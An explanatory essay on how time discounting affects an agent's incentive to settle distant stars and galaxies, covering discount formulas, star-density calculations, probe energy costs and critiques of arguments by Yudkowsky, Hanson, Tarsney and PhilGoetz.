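# Time discounting and the incentive to claim distant cosmic resources

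## What does it mean for an impatient agent to want distant stars?

Time discounting means giving a good less weight the later it comes. A person who would rather have $100 today than $100 next year discounts, and so does a government that weighs the cost of a sea wall against floods eighty years away. Economists usually apply discounting to years or decades, but space settlement involves far longer spans. The nearest star is more than four years away even at the speed of light, and most of the stars a spacecraft could ever reach are billions of years away.

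The resources beyond Earth are vast. Earth catches about half a billionth of the Sun's light, the Milky Way holds more than a hundred billion stars, and billions of other galaxies lie within reach. Almost any goal that matter and energy can serve gives an agent, whether a person, a state or an AI system, some reason to collect these resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the value lost while they sit unused "astronomical waste". But if the agent discounts at a constant rate, the present value of any fixed reward approaches zero as the wait for it grows. So it seems that an impatient agent should leave the distant stars alone, and the question is how far that is true.

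### Discount weights and present value

The discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which an agent marks down a later good. If the markdown is continuous, like compound interest in reverse, a good that arrives in t years has a discount weight of e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. At a rate of 1%, a good that arrives in 100 years has a weight of e^(−1), or about 0.37, so 100 units of it count for as much as 37 units now. At 5%, its weight is e^(−5), or about 0.0067, so 100 units count for less than one unit now. Raising the rate fivefold therefore cuts the weight by a factor of about 55.

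Present value is the sum of all future gains, each multiplied by its weight. It matters here because a star is more like an income than a single gift. One unit a year forever, starting now, has a present value of 1/r, which is 100 units at a discount rate of 1% and 20 at 5%. If the income starts after a century, its present value drops to 37 units at 1% and 0.13 at 5%.

All this assumes that the agent discounts at a constant rate, which economists call exponential discounting. Its appeal is that an agent using it does not reverse its preferences merely because time has passed. Other kinds of discounting give quite different results for long waits.

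### How far away things are

Near the Sun there are roughly 0.004 stars per cubic light-year, or one star in every cube about six light-years on a side. The nearest, Proxima Centauri, is 4.2 light-years away, and the nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is about 2.5 million light-years away. Because space is expanding, a probe that left today at almost the speed of light would never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16 or 17 billion light-years away. Everything within that distance is the reachable universe, and the closer a target is to its edge, the later the probe would arrive, with no upper limit on the travel time.

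The weights below are calculations for the best conceivable case, in which the agent's probe leaves now and travels at the speed of light.

| Destination | Distance (light-years) | Weight at 1% | Weight at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxima Centauri | 4.2 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| A star 100 light-years away | 100 | 0.37 | 0.0067 |
| Centre of the Milky Way | about 26,000 | about 10^−113 | about 10^−565 |
| Andromeda | about 2.5 million | about 10^−10,857 | about 10^−54,287 |

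Even an enormous prize would be worth almost nothing to an impatient agent if it were as far away as Andromeda. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, and a prize of one unit per atom, delivered at that distance, would be worth about 10^−10,777 units to an agent with a 1% annual discount rate.

Settled territory cannot grow fast enough to offset the shrinking discount weights. If the settlement front (the moving outer edge of the settled region) never exceeds a speed v, then after t years everything settled lies inside a sphere of radius vt, whose volume is (4/3)π(vt)^3. Multiplying this volume by the density of stars gives an upper limit on the number of settled stars, which grows with the cube of time. At the speed of light and the local density, the limit is about 0.017 × t^3, or 17,000 stars after a century and eight times as many after two. Even this limit is generous, because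 the Milky Way is a fairly thin disc, so beyond several hundred light-years the count grows more like the square of time, and between galaxies there is almost nothing to settle. An exponential decline eventually outpaces cubic growth, however small the rate. At any constant discount rate above zero, the whole future of settlement therefore has a finite present value, and nearly all of it comes from the years before the exponential decline outpaces the growth in stars.

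### Impatience and the other reasons to discount

Most discounting has nothing to do with impatience in the strict sense. The standard economic formula for the discount rate is r = δ + ηg, which goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey. *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, by Beard and Kaczmarek, explains its terms. The term g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Their product reflects the idea that an extra dollar does less good for someone who is already rich. The remaining term, δ, is pure time preference, which means valuing a good less only because it comes later.

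Climate economics shows how much δ can matter. CORE Econ's *Unit 9 Lenders and borrowers and differences in wealth* contrasts William Nordhaus's discount rate of 4.3% with Nicholas Stern's 1.4%. Nordhaus's figure includes 3% for the way people discount their own future benefits, which he estimated from market interest rates. According to Beard and Kaczmarek, Stern's δ was 0.1%, which he meant only as an allowance for the risk of human extinction. Without those parts, both rates are 1.3%, so the whole gap comes from δ. Nordhaus's critics replied that people's impatience over their own consumption is no reason to discount the needs of later generations.

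Investment returns are another reason to discount. Resources' *Discounting the Future* calls this the opportunity-cost rationale, which holds that a project with distant benefits should help future people at least as much as spending the same money on medical research, education or better technology would. An agent can accept this and still care about the year 3000 as much as about next year. It would choose the better investment, and might well send its probes later, with more to spend on them.

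Extinction risk can lead even a patient agent to give distant goods less weight. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies humanity's long-term prospects, writes the expected value of the future as the integral over time of S(t) · d(t) · n(t) · u(t), where S(t) is the chance of surviving until time t, d(t) is the discount function, n(t) is the number of people, and u(t) is how well their lives go. Because S and d are multiplied together, a perfectly patient agent facing a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year will weigh distant goods just as a risk-free agent with a discount rate of 0.1% would, as long as nothing it does alters the risk.

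Beard and Kaczmarek would rather include the background risk of extinction in δ, because humanity needs to go extinct only once for everything afterwards to be lost. They limit this to risk that the choice in question does not affect. Settlement plausibly does affect it, since a catastrophe that ends life on one planet may leave colonies around other stars untouched, so extinction risk and pure impatience need separate treatment here. An agent that discounts for danger has a reason to spread out and reduce the danger, while an agent that discounts from pure impatience has no comparable reason to become more patient.

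A thought experiment with two sealed colonies can isolate the part of discounting that belongs to the goal itself. The colonies are identical except that one begins in 1,000 years and the other in 2,000. Neither will ever trade, pay interest or face danger, so growth, returns and risk give no reason to choose between them. An agent that still prefers the earlier colony has a pure time preference. At a constant rate of 1% a year, it values that colony about 22,000 times as much as the later one. It must also apply the same factor to colonies that begin in 1,000,000 and 1,001,000 years. Hardly any human would see a meaningful difference between those two, so human impatience does not look much like a constant rate applied over cosmic time.

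### Yudkowsky, Hanson and the googol-fold return

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argued against pure time preference in a January 2008 blog post. MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Against Discount Rates*, summarizes its thesis as the claim that we should not care less about the future than about the present. Yudkowsky accepted discounting for inflation, returns or catastrophe, but rejected the idea that clean water for a poor family matters 5% more in 2008 than in 2009. He pointed out that at a discount of 5% a year, sparing one person from torture today is worth the torture of 168 people a century later. (He multiplied by 0.95 each year; the continuous rate used above gives 148.) He also worried about AI designers who cut off a system's planning after a thousand years to keep the mathematics tidy, since such a system would give no weight to a galaxy exploding in year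 1,001.

A stranger argument in the same post extends the discount curve into the past. Discounting gives earlier goods more weight, so at a 5% rate a good delivered 1,000 years ago would count about 5 × 10^21 times as much as one delivered today. An AI with that goal would have an enormous incentive to put its resources into time travel, however slim the odds. But an agent with no discount rate has a similar problem, because it has an unlimited incentive to pursue any tiny chance of outliving the universe. The problem in both cases seems to come from multiplying huge stakes by tiny probabilities, and removing the discount rate does not solve it.

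Economists can reply to Yudkowsky that people do in fact discount. Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" in 1928, yet Beard and Kaczmarek also quote him describing a picture of the world drawn in perspective, in which "the stars are as small as three-penny bits" and the final cooling of the world has a present value of almost nothing. They defend δ by arguing that people who live at a particular time stand in particular relations to others, such as owing more to their children than to remote descendants, and that those relations weaken with the years. They do not claim that later wellbeing is worth less in itself. These arguments concern what an agent *ought* to value, but predicting what an agent will do about the stars requires only knowing that it has the preference, whether or not the preference is defensible.

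The economist Robin Hanson argued from people's behaviour instead. *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach*, an online essay, quotes his challenge that a 2% annual return over 12,000 years multiplies an investment by a googol (10^100), even after allowing for only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the people of that time exist or receive the money. He argued that anyone who cared about them at all should be desperate to invest for them, yet almost nobody is. His arithmetic is correct, since compounding alone gives a factor of about 10^103, which the one-in-a-thousand chance reduces to about 10^100.

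Hanson's inference is weaker than his arithmetic, because people can fail to invest for reasons other than indifference. One commenter on the essay replaced the single one-in-a-thousand chance with a yearly risk of losing everything. At 0.01% a year, the fund has about a 30% chance of lasting 12,000 years; at 1% a year, the chance is about 4 × 10^−53. Another commenter, the essayist Gwern, cited an estimate that 99% of organisations die within a century, which implies a loss rate of about 4.6% a year, more than double the return. These odds don't defeat Hanson's argument, because nobody knows the true loss rate, and the expected value comes mostly from the chance that it is low. Even a one-in-a-hundred chance that the rate is 0.01% gives the fund about a 0.3% chance of survival.

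Growth at a constant rate can't last 12,000 years, because the territory a civilisation can reach grows only with the cube of time. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra 2018) puts the growth of world power use between 1975 and 2015 at about 2.0% a year. A civilisation that already used the entire output of one star and kept growing at that pace would, after about 800 years, need more stars than lie within 800 light-years, even at the generous uniform density used earlier. It might get more value out of each star for a while, but hardly a googol times more. If its territory grows with the cube of time, its growth rate is 3/t, which is 0.3% a year after a thousand years and 0.03% after ten thousand. The growth and investment reasons for discounting therefore fade on the timescale of settlement, while pure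 time preference stays constant and dominates over long enough waits.

### Two assumptions and three questions

Two assumptions about the agent's goal keep the calculations simple. One is that value grows in proportion to resources, so that a second star is worth as much as the first. (In Ramsey's formula this sets η to zero, which removes the growth term.) An agent that values each extra star less, as people with ordinary appetites would, has even less reason to want distant ones. The other assumption is that goods count wherever they are. An agent that wants flourishing cities, or paperclips, gains as soon as they exist at the distant star. An agent that needs goods or information sent home must also wait for the return trip. At a discount rate of 1% a year, that cuts the weight of a star 100 light-years away from 0.37 to 0.14.

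Even with the goal fixed, "does the agent want the distant stars?" can mean several things. It can mean what share of the agent's present value lies far away, how much the agent would give up now to get there, or where settlement would eventually stop. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

Suppose an agent with a 5% annual discount rate owns the Sun's full output and could start using a similar star, 100 light-years away, in a century. The Sun is worth 20 years of output in present value and the distant star 0.13 years, less than 1% of the total. But 0.13 years of output is about 49 days' worth, or more than two trillion times the energy humanity now uses in a year, and the agent would spend up to that much energy to claim the star. Whether it launches a probe therefore depends on how much energy the probe requires, not on the star's small share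 of the total.

The limit of settlement is different again, because home doesn't have to supply every journey. Once a colony exists, it can build the next probe from local material. Seen from home, the resources used for that second hop and the gain from it both lie far in the future, and discounting for the years before the launch reduces their value by the same factor. Whether the hop is worthwhile therefore depends on how the gain compares with the resources used at the colony, given the length of that one hop.

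## How much of the universe still counts at a given discount rate?

At a discount rate of 5%, a star 100 light-years away counts for less than 1% of the Sun. But at the local density, about 500 stars lie between 100 and 101 light-years away, and together they count for more than three Suns. The share of an agent's present value that lies far away depends on how fast each star's weight falls with distance and how fast the number of stars at that distance rises.

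### Adding up the stars

Suppose a settlement front leaves home today and spreads in every direction at a constant speed v, through space with n stars per cubic light-year. Each star yields one unit of value a year from when the front reaches it, and the home star yields the same from today. The total value excludes the cost of the probes.

After t years the front is a sphere of radius vt, with a surface area of 4π(vt)^2. Over the following year it advances by a distance v, so it takes in about 4πnv^3t^2 new stars. On arrival each of these is worth 1/r, the present value of one unit a year forever, and seen from today that 1/r carries a weight of e^(−rt). The total is therefore

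∫ 4πnv^3t^2 × (1/r) × e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to infinity, = 8πnv^3/r^4,

because the integral of t^2 e^(−rt) over all time is 2/r^3. The home star is worth 1/r, so dividing by that gives

value of the settled stars ÷ value of the home star = 8πnv^3/r^3.

The ratio is exactly six times the number of stars within the distance the front travels in 1/r years. That distance is v/r, and a sphere of that radius holds (4/3)πn(v/r)^3 stars. At a discount rate of 1% a year, with the front moving at the speed of light, the sphere has a radius of 100 light-years and holds about 16,800 stars, so the settled stars are together worth about 100,000 times as much as the home star.

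The value is proportional to the density of stars, n. Speed and patience have a much larger effect, because each extends the sphere in three dimensions. Doubling the speed multiplies the ratio by eight, and so does halving the discount rate. Physics limits an agent's speed to that of light but doesn't limit its patience.

The assumption that stars yield value forever has little effect here. At a 1% discount rate, everything a star yields after its first thousand years adds less than 0.005% to its value on arrival. It also doesn't matter whether the agent draws a steady income from each star or burns the whole star at once. As long as it treats every star the same way, a star at distance d is worth e^(−rd/v) home stars, and the ratio is the sum of those weights.

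The table gives results for a front that moves at the speed of light through space with 0.004 stars per cubic light-year. The last two columns show how long the front takes to reach the stars that supply 50% and 95% of the settled value.

| Discount rate | Value of settled stars (home star = 1) | 50% of value reached by | 95% of value reached by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 100 | year 27 | year 63 |
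| 3% | about 3,700 | year 89 | year 210 |
| 1% | about 100,000 | year 267 | year 630 |
| 0.1% | about 100 million | year 2,670 | year 6,300 |

The years come from stopping the same integral at a time T. The stars reached by then supply a share of 1 − e^(−rT)(1 + rT + ½(rT)^2) of the settled value, which is one half when T is 2.67/r and 95% when T is 6.30/r. This share doesn't depend on the front's speed, so a slower front has a smaller total value but reaches each share at the same time. These values of T are arrival dates, and the income comes later. At a 1% discount rate, the stars that supply half the value are reached by year 267, but it takes until year 367 for half of the discounted income to come in.

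In the 1% case, the discounted value of the stars newly reached each year rises until year 200, then falls as discounting outpaces the growth in their number. In year 10 the front reaches about five new stars, worth 4.5 home stars after discounting. In year 100 it reaches about 500, worth 185, and in year 200 about 2,000, worth 272. The 50,000 stars it reaches in year 1,000 are worth only 2.3 home stars, and the 200,000 it reaches in year 2,000 are worth less than a thousandth of one.

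Even at a 3% discount rate, which economists would consider ordinary, the stars are worth an enormous amount relative to home. But almost none of the reachable universe counts. Even at 0.1%, 95% of the settled value lies within 6,300 light-years, which is less than one part in 10^19 of the volume the agent could eventually reach.

### What the ratio takes for granted

The density of 0.004 is a little high. *The 10 parsec sample in the Gaia era* (Reylé, Jardine and colleagues, 2023) lists 371 stars and 85 brown dwarfs (objects too small to burn hydrogen) within 10 parsecs, or 32.6 light-years. That is about 0.0026 stars per cubic light-year, or 0.0031 with the brown dwarfs included. Using 0.0026 cuts every ratio in the table by about a third, which hardly matters when the ratios run from 100 to 100 million.

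It matters more that the density isn't uniform, because the Milky Way is a thin disc. As a rough correction, suppose the density falls by a factor of e for every 1,000 light-years above or below the Sun. The ratio is then about 99 at 10%, 3,500 at 3% and 87,000 at 1%, all close to the values in the table. At 0.1% it is about 38 million instead of 100 million. At 0.01% the uniform formula is too inaccurate to use, since it gives 100 billion while the thin-disc version gives about 5 billion. At that rate the galaxy's dense centre and outer edge matter too.

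According to *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024), settlers starting near the centre could fill the whole galaxy in about 500,000 years. For an agent with a discount rate of 0.1%, everything after the first 10,000 years would add less than 1% to the project's value.

The formula also fails at very high discount rates. It gives a break-even rate of about 46% a year, at which the settled stars together are worth as much as the home star. At that rate, a good due next year is worth only 63% of the same good today. But 1/r is then little more than two years, and no star is two light-years away. *Interstellar trade is possible* (2017), a blog post on the economics of trade between stars, lists the next nearest after Proxima Centauri as Barnard's Star, at 5.9 light-years, and Luhman 16, at 6.6. About 31% of the value in the smooth formula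 comes from imaginary stars closer than Proxima when the rate is 46%, compared with only about 1% when it is 10%. The break-even rate is therefore rough, and using the density from the census puts it nearer 40%. Either figure is far above any rate that economists use for public projects.

The break-even rate is proportional to speed. At a tenth of the speed of light, it drops to about 4.6%. An agent with a 3% rate still values the settled stars at 3.7 times its home star, but an agent with a 10% rate values them at only a tenth of its home star.

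A late start matters even more to an impatient agent. If the front can't leave for another century, the value of every settled star is multiplied by a further e^(−100r). The ratio at 1% falls from 100,000 to 37,000, which changes little. At 3% it falls from 3,700 to about 185, and at 10% from 100 to about 0.005. With a century's delay and travel at the speed of light, the break-even rate is about 6%. So the result for a 10% agent holds only if the agent is nearly ready to launch.

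### The same integral with cautious numbers

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney uses almost the same integral to ask whether we can predict the far future well enough to support longtermism, the view that what we ought to do now depends mainly on effects in the far future. He models a civilisation that spreads through space at a constant speed, so its value grows with the cube of time. His r is the yearly rate of events that would cancel whatever difference we make today, such as a later extinction, or the rise of another civilisation that would have replaced ours anyway. Like the extinction risk in Ord's formula, r acts as a discount rate but does not reflect impatience.

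His timetable agrees with the one above. At a rate of 0.01% a year, he finds that the yearly contribution to value peaks after about 30,000 years (3/r) and that 99% of the value has accrued after about 100,000 (10/r). He counts value when it accrues, so his peak comes later than the 2/r for arrivals. He also finds that cutting r by a factor of ten can raise the total value ten-thousandfold, which matches the r^4 in the present value of the settled stars. One power of r cancels in the ratio because a lower rate also raises the home star's value.

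Tarsney chose most of his inputs to be unfavourable to longtermism, and they give much lower ratios. He assumes that the settlement front moves at a tenth of the speed of light and that an average settled star produces a twentieth of the value that Earth does. For stellar density, he uses the average within 130,000 light-years of Earth, about 2.2 × 10^−5 stars per cubic light-year. With these inputs, the formula above makes the settled stars worth only 0.028 times as much as Earth at a discount rate of 1% and about 28 times as much at 0.1%, with break-even near 0.3%.

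At the same discount rate, 100,000 and 0.028 differ by a factor of about 3.6 million. Speed contributes a factor of 1,000, density about 180 and yield 20. Density is the easiest to dispute, and Tarsney himself notes that stars are more abundant within 100 light-years of Earth than his average implies. Using the local density of 0.004 with his other numbers gives a ratio of about 5 at 1% and a break-even rate of about 1.7%. How fast a front could move is much harder to estimate, as is how much an average star would yield, since most stars are dim red dwarfs. The claim that the stars dominate at 3% therefore depends on fast probes and productive stars, but at 0.1% they dominate even with Tarsney's numbers.

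His results also show when other galaxies start to matter. Cutting r from one in a million a year to one in ten million raises the total value only about thirtyfold, because by then the front has left the Milky Way and is crossing nearly empty space. Tenfold cuts raise the value ten-thousandfold again only at still lower rates, once most of the value comes from outside the galaxy. For a probe travelling at the speed of light, each star in Andromeda has a discount weight of about 10^−11 at a rate of one in 100,000 a year, and about 0.08 at one in a million. An agent therefore needs a discount rate of roughly one in a million a year or lower before even the nearest large galaxy makes much difference to its plans.

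### A proof that the future doesn't matter

In the LessWrong post *Rationalists don't care about the future*, PhilGoetz (2011) drew the opposite conclusion from much the same mathematics. He argued that standard assumptions about maximising utility and discounting imply that we shouldn't care about the future at all. He didn't welcome this conclusion, and asked readers to find a convincing way around it.

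His model assumes very favourable conditions for settlement. Technology has already reached its physical limits, so settlers put each star to the best possible use almost at once. They expand at the speed of light from the centre of the galaxy, where stars are densest, and the stars never run out. He treats the galaxy as a flat disc with a radius of 50,000 light-years and 100 billion stars. The density of stars falls linearly from the centre to zero at the edge, so the number in use after t years is about 120t^2 − 0.0016t^3. He drops the second term, which makes the future look slightly better but hardly affects the answer.

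He used the return on investment as the discount rate and assumed that investments double roughly every ten years. A good therefore counts for half as much for every ten years it is delayed, which is a continuous rate of about 6.9% a year. The present value of the whole expansion is the integral of 120t^2 e^(−at), where a is 0.0693.

PhilGoetz reported a total of about 6,006, of which 5,805 came from the first ten years. All later years contributed 3.3%. He also considered minds that run 100 times faster than ours and discount by their own sense of time, and found that for them the first ten years held all but 2 × 10^−27 of the value. He concluded that "we need not even consider expansion beyond our planet", and that the eventual extinction of all life, if life never left one planet, would scarcely matter in the calculation. He took this as a reason not to hand the universe to a rational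 maximiser of expected utility.

### The first ten years and the rest

The figures of 6,006 and 5,805 are correct, but PhilGoetz attached the second one to the wrong period. The integral gives e^(−at)(t^2/a + 2t/a^2 + 2/a^3), which is the value still to come after year t. At t = 0 it equals 6,006, the total. (He left out the factor of 120, which doesn't affect the shares.) At t = 10 it equals 5,805, so 96.7% of the value comes after the first ten years. The first ten years supply the remaining 201, or 3.3%.

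A commenter called Dreaded_Anomaly pointed this out. The same commenter had caught a different mistake in an earlier version of the integral, and PhilGoetz had fixed it. With the factor of 120 restored, Dreaded_Anomaly calculated 24,008 for the first ten years out of a total of 720,667.

In the comments on *Rationalists don't care about the future*, PhilGoetz objected that 97% of the value couldn't come after the first ten years, because with a halving time of ten years, about half should come in the first ten. That would be right for a constant income, but in his model income grows with the square of time. In year 20 the settlers hold four times as many stars as in year 10, each given half the weight, so the discounted income has doubled. It keeps rising until about year 29. PhilGoetz noticed that the online calculator Wolfram Alpha gave the same answer as he did for the fast minds but a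 different one for ordinary minds, and he suspected the calculator. Dreaded_Anomaly got Wolfram Alpha's answer from several other programs and a pocket calculator, but PhilGoetz declined to spend more time on a post with three votes.

Once corrected, his model is a strong argument for expansion. At his discount rate, a single star is worth about 14 years of its own output, and the expansion is worth about 50,000 times that. The ratio is so high largely because the expansion starts from the crowded centre of the galaxy. If it starts from the Sun, with the local density of stars and a front moving at the speed of light, the ratio at a 6.9% discount rate is about 300, and half of that value comes from stars that the front reaches within 39 years. The future would count for somewhat less if settlers burned each star out as they reached it, but the drop would be smaller than he suggested, because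 about 85% of the value would still come after the first ten years.

His conclusion does hold for fast minds. A mind that runs 100 times faster and discounts by its own clock has a rate of about 693% per calendar year, though whether it should discount that way is a separate question. At that rate, Proxima Centauri is worth about 2 × 10^−13 as much as the Sun. PhilGoetz thought a speed-up of 1,000 was a conservative forecast for software minds, so he may have considered this the more important case. Delay also supports his conclusion. If ordinary minds with his 6.9% rate had to wait a century before launching, the value of the nearby stars would drop from 300 times that of the Sun to about 0.3 times. That wouldn't justify ignoring them, but it would make an expensive project much less attractive.

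### Where the discount rate comes from

The post's discount rate is also in tension with its model of growth. PhilGoetz took the rate from investment returns, but these can't keep doubling money every ten years once his settlers' economy grows only with the square of time. One commenter raised this objection. Another, Steve_Rayhawk, added that investors who discount at the market rate may only be accounting for what else their money could earn. The 6.9% rate therefore makes sense over cosmic time only for an agent whose own goal includes discounting at that rate.

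PhilGoetz acknowledged that exponential growth would change the result. He credited another commenter, Carl Shulman, with the idea that a loophole in physics might let settlement itself expand exponentially, and added that new knowledge might raise the value of each star exponentially forever. In the second case, if every star's yield, including the home star's, grows at a rate g, the ratio in the formula above becomes 8πnv^3/(r − g)^3. With r at 5% and g at 3%, it rises from about 800 to about 12,600. If g rose to r and stayed there, the total would be infinite despite discounting. Such permanent growth seems very unlikely, since a star has only so much matter and energy. Still, as one commenter replied, an agent that is only 99% sure that faster-than-light travel is impossible should count one hundredth of the value of a civilisation that achieves it. That argument has the same weakness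 as the time-travel argument against discounting, because its conclusion depends entirely on a tiny chance of an enormous prize.

The most popular comments accepted the post's main claim but complained about its length. Manfred restated the claim in a few lines, and gjm called the post a laborious way of saying that a decaying exponential beats a modest polynomial. Both were right about the long run, but that comparison doesn't show when the decay takes over or how much has accumulated by then. At a discount rate of 6.9%, with a front leaving the Sun today at light speed, the stars reached in a single year are still worth more than one Sun after discounting until about year 85, when the front has passed about 10,000 stars.

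## When does a settlement mission pay, and where would expansion stop?

These totals do not include the cost of getting there. At a discount rate of 1%, a star that a probe will reach in 1,000 years is worth less than 0.005% as much as the Sun, but the probe would still be well worth sending if it cost a trillionth of what the Sun is worth.

### What a probe costs

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how much energy it would take to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy within reach. They considered what known physics allows rather than what anyone could build soon. They made the broad assumptions that people will eventually be able to do deliberately whatever nature does, and that they can automate any task they can perform.

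The payload in their main design is a 30-gram replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds copies of itself and other equipment from local material. They based the weight on nature, where a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. Their upper limit was a 500-ton replicator that Robert Freitas designed in 1980, which would need 500 years to copy itself.

The fuel needed to stop a probe weighs far more than its payload. A fixed launcher, such as a long row of magnetic coils, can accelerate the probe, but the probe must carry its own fuel for braking, and the amount needed rises exponentially with the speed the probe must lose. Slowing a 30-gram payload from half the speed of light with a nuclear fission rocket requires a probe of about 31 tons, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 35. A 35-ton probe launched at that speed has a kinetic energy of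 4.9 × 10^20 joules, close to what humanity now uses in a year. The Sun emits that much energy in slightly more than a millionth of a second.

To power the launches, "Eternity in Six Hours" proposes dismantling Mercury and turning half of it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The first square kilometre of panels powers the mining of material for more panels, so capacity grows exponentially and dismantling the planet takes only 31 years. The paper assumes that the swarm captures a third of the Sun's output and that the launcher wastes half of the energy it receives. Even so, half an hour of the swarm's output would send two fission probes to each of 116 million galaxies. The six hours in the title refer to launching faster probes with fusion rockets, which travel at 80% of light speed and can reach 760 million galaxies. With 500-ton replicators, those launches would take 11,400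 years instead of six hours.

Armstrong and Sandberg think the weakest part of the design is its assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust. At these speeds, a grain of dust hits like a grenade. Because dust is much denser inside a galaxy than between galaxies, they concede that probes bound for other galaxies may have to leave from staging points outside the Milky Way.

Slower probes need even less energy. In the preprint *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, independent researcher Ivliev (2026) estimates that a 10-kilogram probe at 1% of light speed has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10^13 joules, about ten million times less than the fission probe's. That figure leaves out launcher losses.

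So a civilisation with a star's output would have enough energy for the launches, but an impatient one might not want them. For an agent with a 1% discount rate, even Andromeda is too far away to be worth the wait, however much energy the agent has.

### How far a probe from home can pay its way

Let C be what the agent spends now, and B what the destination is worth at the moment the probe arrives. A journey of D light-years at speed v takes D/v years, so the mission pays if B × e^(−rD/v) is greater than C. Taking logarithms gives the greatest distance at which it still pays, the launch reach:

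D* = (v/r) × ln(B/C)

Suppose the destination is worth a trillion times the cost of the probe, the discount rate is 1% a year, and the probe travels at half the speed of light. Then v/r is 50 light-years and ln(10^12) is 27.6, so the launch reach is about 1,380 light-years. Squaring the ratio of value to cost, so that the destination is worth a trillion trillion times the cost, only doubles the reach to about 2,760 light-years. Each tenfold increase in the ratio adds about 115 light-years. Halving the discount rate, by contrast, roughly doubles the whole distance.

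A benefit-cost ratio (B/C) of a trillion is cautious if Armstrong and Sandberg are right about costs. Launching two of their fission probes takes about 2 × 10^21 joules, including losses. A swarm around a star like the Sun would collect about 4 × 10^33 joules a year, or 4 × 10^35 in present value at a discount rate of 1%. B/C is then about 2 × 10^14, and the launch reach is about 1,650 light-years. Replacing the 30-gram replicator with the 500-ton one increases the launch energy 17 million times but only halves the reach, to about 820 light-years. Most of the result therefore holds even if these cost estimates are wrong by a factor of a million.

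B also depends on r, because a more patient agent places more value on the star's later income. If B/C is 10^12 at a discount rate of 1%, it is 10^13 at 0.1% and 10^11 at 10%. The launch reach is then about 15,000 light-years at 0.1% and 127 at 10%, so each tenfold cut in the rate extends the reach slightly more than tenfold.

Delay at the destination also shortens the agent's reach. If the replicator needs 500 years before the star yields anything, as Freitas's might, the agent must discount for those years. At a 1% annual discount rate and half the speed of light, the delay reduces the agent's reach by 250 light-years, regardless of the star's distance.

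An agent would send probes well beyond the region that holds most of the value it gains from settlement. If settlement spreads at half the speed of light, an agent with a 1% annual discount rate gets 95% of that value from stars within about 315 light-years. It would still send probes to stars four times as far away because each one is worth more to it than the probe, even though those distant stars add little to the total.

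### Each colony can pay for the next one

In the missions considered so far, the home system supplies all the resources. But a colony has its own star to draw on. Wiley (2011) points out in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* that when probes replicate themselves, the systems they reach supply the resources for the mission, and the home system supplies only the first generation of probes.

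Suppose a colony wants the same things as its founder and discounts at the same rate. It compares the cost of a probe, paid on the spot, with the value of the next star after a hop of τ years. The hop pays if B × e^(−rτ) > C, or

r < ln(B/C) ÷ τ

With B/C at 10^12 and a ten-year hop, the right-hand side is 2.76, so the hop passes at any discount rate up to about 276% a year. An agent that impatient also values the star's income less. If B/C is 10^12 at a rate of 1% and falls as the rate rises, the limit drops to about 222%. The test doesn't depend on the colony's distance from home, so a colony 50,000 light-years away faces the same choice as one near the Sun.

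The founder would agree with the colony's decision. If the probe leaves in year T, then seen from home today the hop is worth

e^(−rT) × (B × e^(−rτ) − C)

The first factor may be very small. At a discount rate of 1%, a launch 100,000 years from now has a weight of about 10^−434. But this factor multiplies both the gain and the cost, so it can't change the sign of the hop's present value. To the founder, that value is tiny but positive, so the founder has no reason to instruct its colonies to stop. D* is the farthest the founder will send a probe directly from home, and settlement can continue far beyond it.

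This cancellation works only if the colony couldn't have used the resources sooner. That is true of starlight, because nobody can use the light of year 100,000 in year one. But a colony that stores fuel for a later launch gives up using it today, so an impatient colony would rather burn it right away. If colonies could use up a whole star at once, they would launch their probes on arrival or not at all.

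When a probe reaches a star, the next one is sometimes out of range. In *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019) simulated a settlement front whose probes have a limited range and can use only some of the stars. They found that nearly all usable systems form one connected network once a cube with sides equal to the probe's range contains an average of about 0.88 usable systems. Below that density, the front could run out of targets and stop if the stars stood still. With their figure for the density of nearby stars, a probe needs a range of about 7.3 light-years to reach that threshold if every system is usable, 16 if one in ten is, and 73 if one in a thousand is.

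But the stars drift past one another at about 30 kilometres a second, so a stranded colony can wait for a target to come within range. If one system in ten is usable and the range is only 7.3 light-years, the paper's formula for encounters gives a wait of about 260,000 years. A colony living on starlight loses nothing by waiting, because it spends resources on the probe only when it launches, but one that has to save fuel for the launch would find the wait worthwhile only at a discount rate below about 0.01%.

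### Where the gaps are too wide

The launch reach still matters, but as the widest gap that settlement can cross in one hop. An agent with an ordinary discount rate could cross all but a few of the gaps inside the Milky Way, but the gaps outside it are enormous. Reaching Andromeda takes five million years at half light speed. Even if the galaxy is worth 10^24 times the cost of the probe, the hop is worthwhile only at discount rates below about 0.001% a year. Galaxies outside the Local Group, the small cluster that gravity holds together around the Milky Way and Andromeda, are farther still. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022) lists NGC 300, about 6 million light-years away, as the nearest large one.

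The table applies the hop test to several gaps, again at half light speed.

| Hop | Distance (light-years) | Travel time (years) | Assumed B/C | Highest discount rate that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbouring star | 5 | 10 | 10^12 | 276% |
| The next usable star, if one in a thousand is usable | 73 | 145 | 10^12 | 19% |
| Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy near ours | 160,000 | 320,000 | 10^24 | 0.017% |
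| Andromeda | 2.5 million | 5 million | 10^24 | 0.0011% |
| NGC 300 | 6 million | 12 million | 10^24 | 0.0005% |

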